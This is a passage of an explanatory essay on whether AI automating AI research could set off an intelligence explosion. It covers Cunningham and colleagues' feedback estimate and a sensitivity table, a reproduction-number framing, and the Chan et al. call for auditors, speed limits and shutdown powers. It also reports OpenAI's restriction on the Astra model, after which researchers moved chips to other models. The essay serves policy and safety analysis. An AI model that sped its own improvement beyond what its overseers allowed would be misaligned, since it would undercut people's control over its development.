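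3. More efficient training produces a better model, just as more computing power would. Judging by past models, each 1 per cent adds about 0.065 points.

A gain of one point therefore leads to a further gain of 6.5 × *x* points. This further gain is at least one point if *x* is at least 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, which means each new point must make research at least about 15 per cent more productive.

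To estimate the actual value, Cunningham and colleagues start with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers at all. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more. If productivity quadrupled over those 16 points, as Anthropic's staff estimated, then

$$x\approx\frac{\ln 4}{16}\approx 0.09$$

This value is below the threshold. One point leads to about 0.56 of a point, which leads to about 0.32, and so on, for a total of about 2.3 points. AI would more than double the effect of each improvement, but each further gain would still be smaller than the last. To reach the threshold, productivity would have had to rise nearly twelvefold over the same 16 points.

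The conclusion is sensitive to the inputs. The table uses the same formula but changes one input at a time:

| Inputs | Gain needed per point | Estimated gain per point |
|---|---|---|
| As chosen by Cunningham and colleagues | 15% | 9% |
| Training efficiency rises tenfold a year, not threefold | 7% | 9% |
| Productivity doubled, not quadrupled | 15% | 4% |
| The fourfold gain applies only to people's work, a third of the total effort | 15% | 3% |
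| The whole fourfold gain came in the last 8 of the 16 points | 15% | 17% |

Each of these changes is plausible. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 estimate that training efficiency grows tenfold a year. METR's survey of technical workers found self-reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times. The calculation also combines a poll about Mythos Preview with a different model's score.

The last row matters because Tom Cunningham and colleagues think that *x* is rising. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, because neither early model was much use to them. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. An average since early 2025 could therefore be well below the current value. In a note for METR (2026), Whitfill and Cunningham call the calibration "very loose"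 and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

The recent pace of progress doesn't settle the matter either. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) describes the feedback with a reproduction number, similar to the one epidemiologists use for how many people each patient infects. Above 1, each improvement leads to larger ones. A laboratory could pass 1 before anyone noticed progress speeding up, just as an epidemic can start with a handful of cases. Progress can also be fast below 1 if it has other sources, such as a growing supply of chips. The missing doubling at Anthropic is therefore evidence that the feedback has been modest so far, but it is weak evidence of how close the reproduction number is to 1.

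### Spurts that run out, and money that keeps them going

Even if the feedback passed the threshold, it might later fall back below it. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help with some parts of model training much more than others, which could produce a temporary "growth spurt". Suppose training a model involves two processes that each cost $50 million, and AI can improve only one of them. Repeatedly halving that cost brings the total from $100 million to $75 million, then $62.5 million, but never below $50 million. Some parts also have limited room to improve. For example, a kernel that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast.

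The acceleration might also be narrow. The feedback depends only on the abilities that help to improve AI, so a system could improve quickly at coding, mathematics and other work that a computer can check, but only slowly at work that is harder to judge. Such progress could be very fast inside a laboratory and have much less effect on the rest of the economy. It might not stay narrow, though, because the system could discover, for example, a way for models to keep learning while people use them.

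Most of these calculations hold the number of chips fixed, but companies that sell better models can afford more chips. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) includes this financial feedback. Its simple simulation assumes that AI already does all software research, which no laboratory has achieved, and 5 per cent of the work in other sectors. Growth then becomes infinite within six years. Infinite growth is impossible, so the result means only that growth accelerates until something outside the model stops it.

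### The warning of September 2026

The paper by Chan and colleagues appeared on 28 September. Its authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. The company scientists signed in a personal capacity, according to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026).

Chan and colleagues argue that automating AI research could compress years of progress into months or less, and that governments should prepare before this happens. Only a few thousand people now do research on the most advanced models. Because companies can run many copies of an AI system at once, full automation could add the equivalent of millions more, and these automated researchers would improve as the models did. Chan and colleagues consider such an acceleration a serious possibility, not a certainty.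 According to InfoCom, they caution that limited hardware, work that is hard to automate, and diminishing returns could slow or prevent an intelligence explosion.

董 reports in *AI教父”Hinton首篇RSI论文* that Chan and colleagues cite estimates of *r*, the returns to research, between about 1.2 and 1.9 from three areas of AI research. If AI did all the research and these returns held, progress could become ten times as fast within about a year and a half, so a year's progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

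Cunningham and colleagues calculated how strong the feedback is while people still do much of the work, and Chan and colleagues describe what might follow once people do none of it, so their findings don't conflict. Chan and colleagues' numbers are open to the objection about experiments, because the estimates they cite are well below Ho and Whitfill's threshold of 3 for a fixed number of chips.

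Researchers and companies also disagree about when full automation might come. In *Automating AI Research*, Clark (May 2026) gave a probability of at least 60 per cent that AI could build its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher, working under human supervision, by March 2028. For *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than staff at the leading companies. Company staff see new systems first, but they work among people who expect those systems to succeed. Researchers' views may have shifted since then. Hinton wrote on 3 October 2026 that the idea of an intelligence explosion is old, but that many leading researchers have only recently come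 to believe it could happen soon.

Chan and colleagues want governments to place auditors inside the leading companies and require reports on how much research AI does, how fast it progresses and how the companies divide their research spending. These reports would supply much of the data that Cunningham and colleagues lack. Other proposals include a speed limit on the growth of AI's capabilities and the means to shut down dangerous experiments.

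A speed limit would have to cover more than one model. On 7 August OpenAI restricted work on Astra after early evidence that the model might be dangerously good at hacking. Over the next week, the number of chips assigned to Astra-class models for reinforcement learning fell by 59.2 per cent, but the number assigned to other models rose by 17.2 per cent, which made up for about 85 per cent of the fall. The researchers had apparently found other uses for the chips, so the restriction mostly redirected their work.

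### The kind of system that is closing the loop

The agents in this cycle run on language models whose design owes little to the brain, yet they already help to build their successors. Cunningham and colleagues' calculation gives the same result whether a 15 per cent gain in research productivity comes from a transformer or an emulated scientist, because none of its quantities depends on whether a model works like a brain. AI's lack of resemblance to a brain therefore does not rule out an intelligence explosion, although nobody has yet observed one.

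The cycle is much weaker evidence about task-specific tools. The model that found the faulty debugging option can also write code, propose hypotheses and interpret experiments, and the laboratories rely on this range. Even the "narrow" acceleration that Cunningham and colleagues describe would need one or more systems that could together do most of what AI researchers do. That range of work is narrow compared with the whole economy's but much broader than AlphaFold's.

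Anthropic's speed exercise comes closest to the work of a single-task tool, because people supply the code, the goal and the correctness checks. A program that could only speed up code might well match Mythos Preview's 52-fold gain. Someone would still have to decide what to optimise next, and there is a limit to how fast each piece of code can run. A company could instead combine many such tools, as Drexler proposed, but the figures from Anthropic and OpenAI come from general-purpose agents, so they don't show whether that would work.
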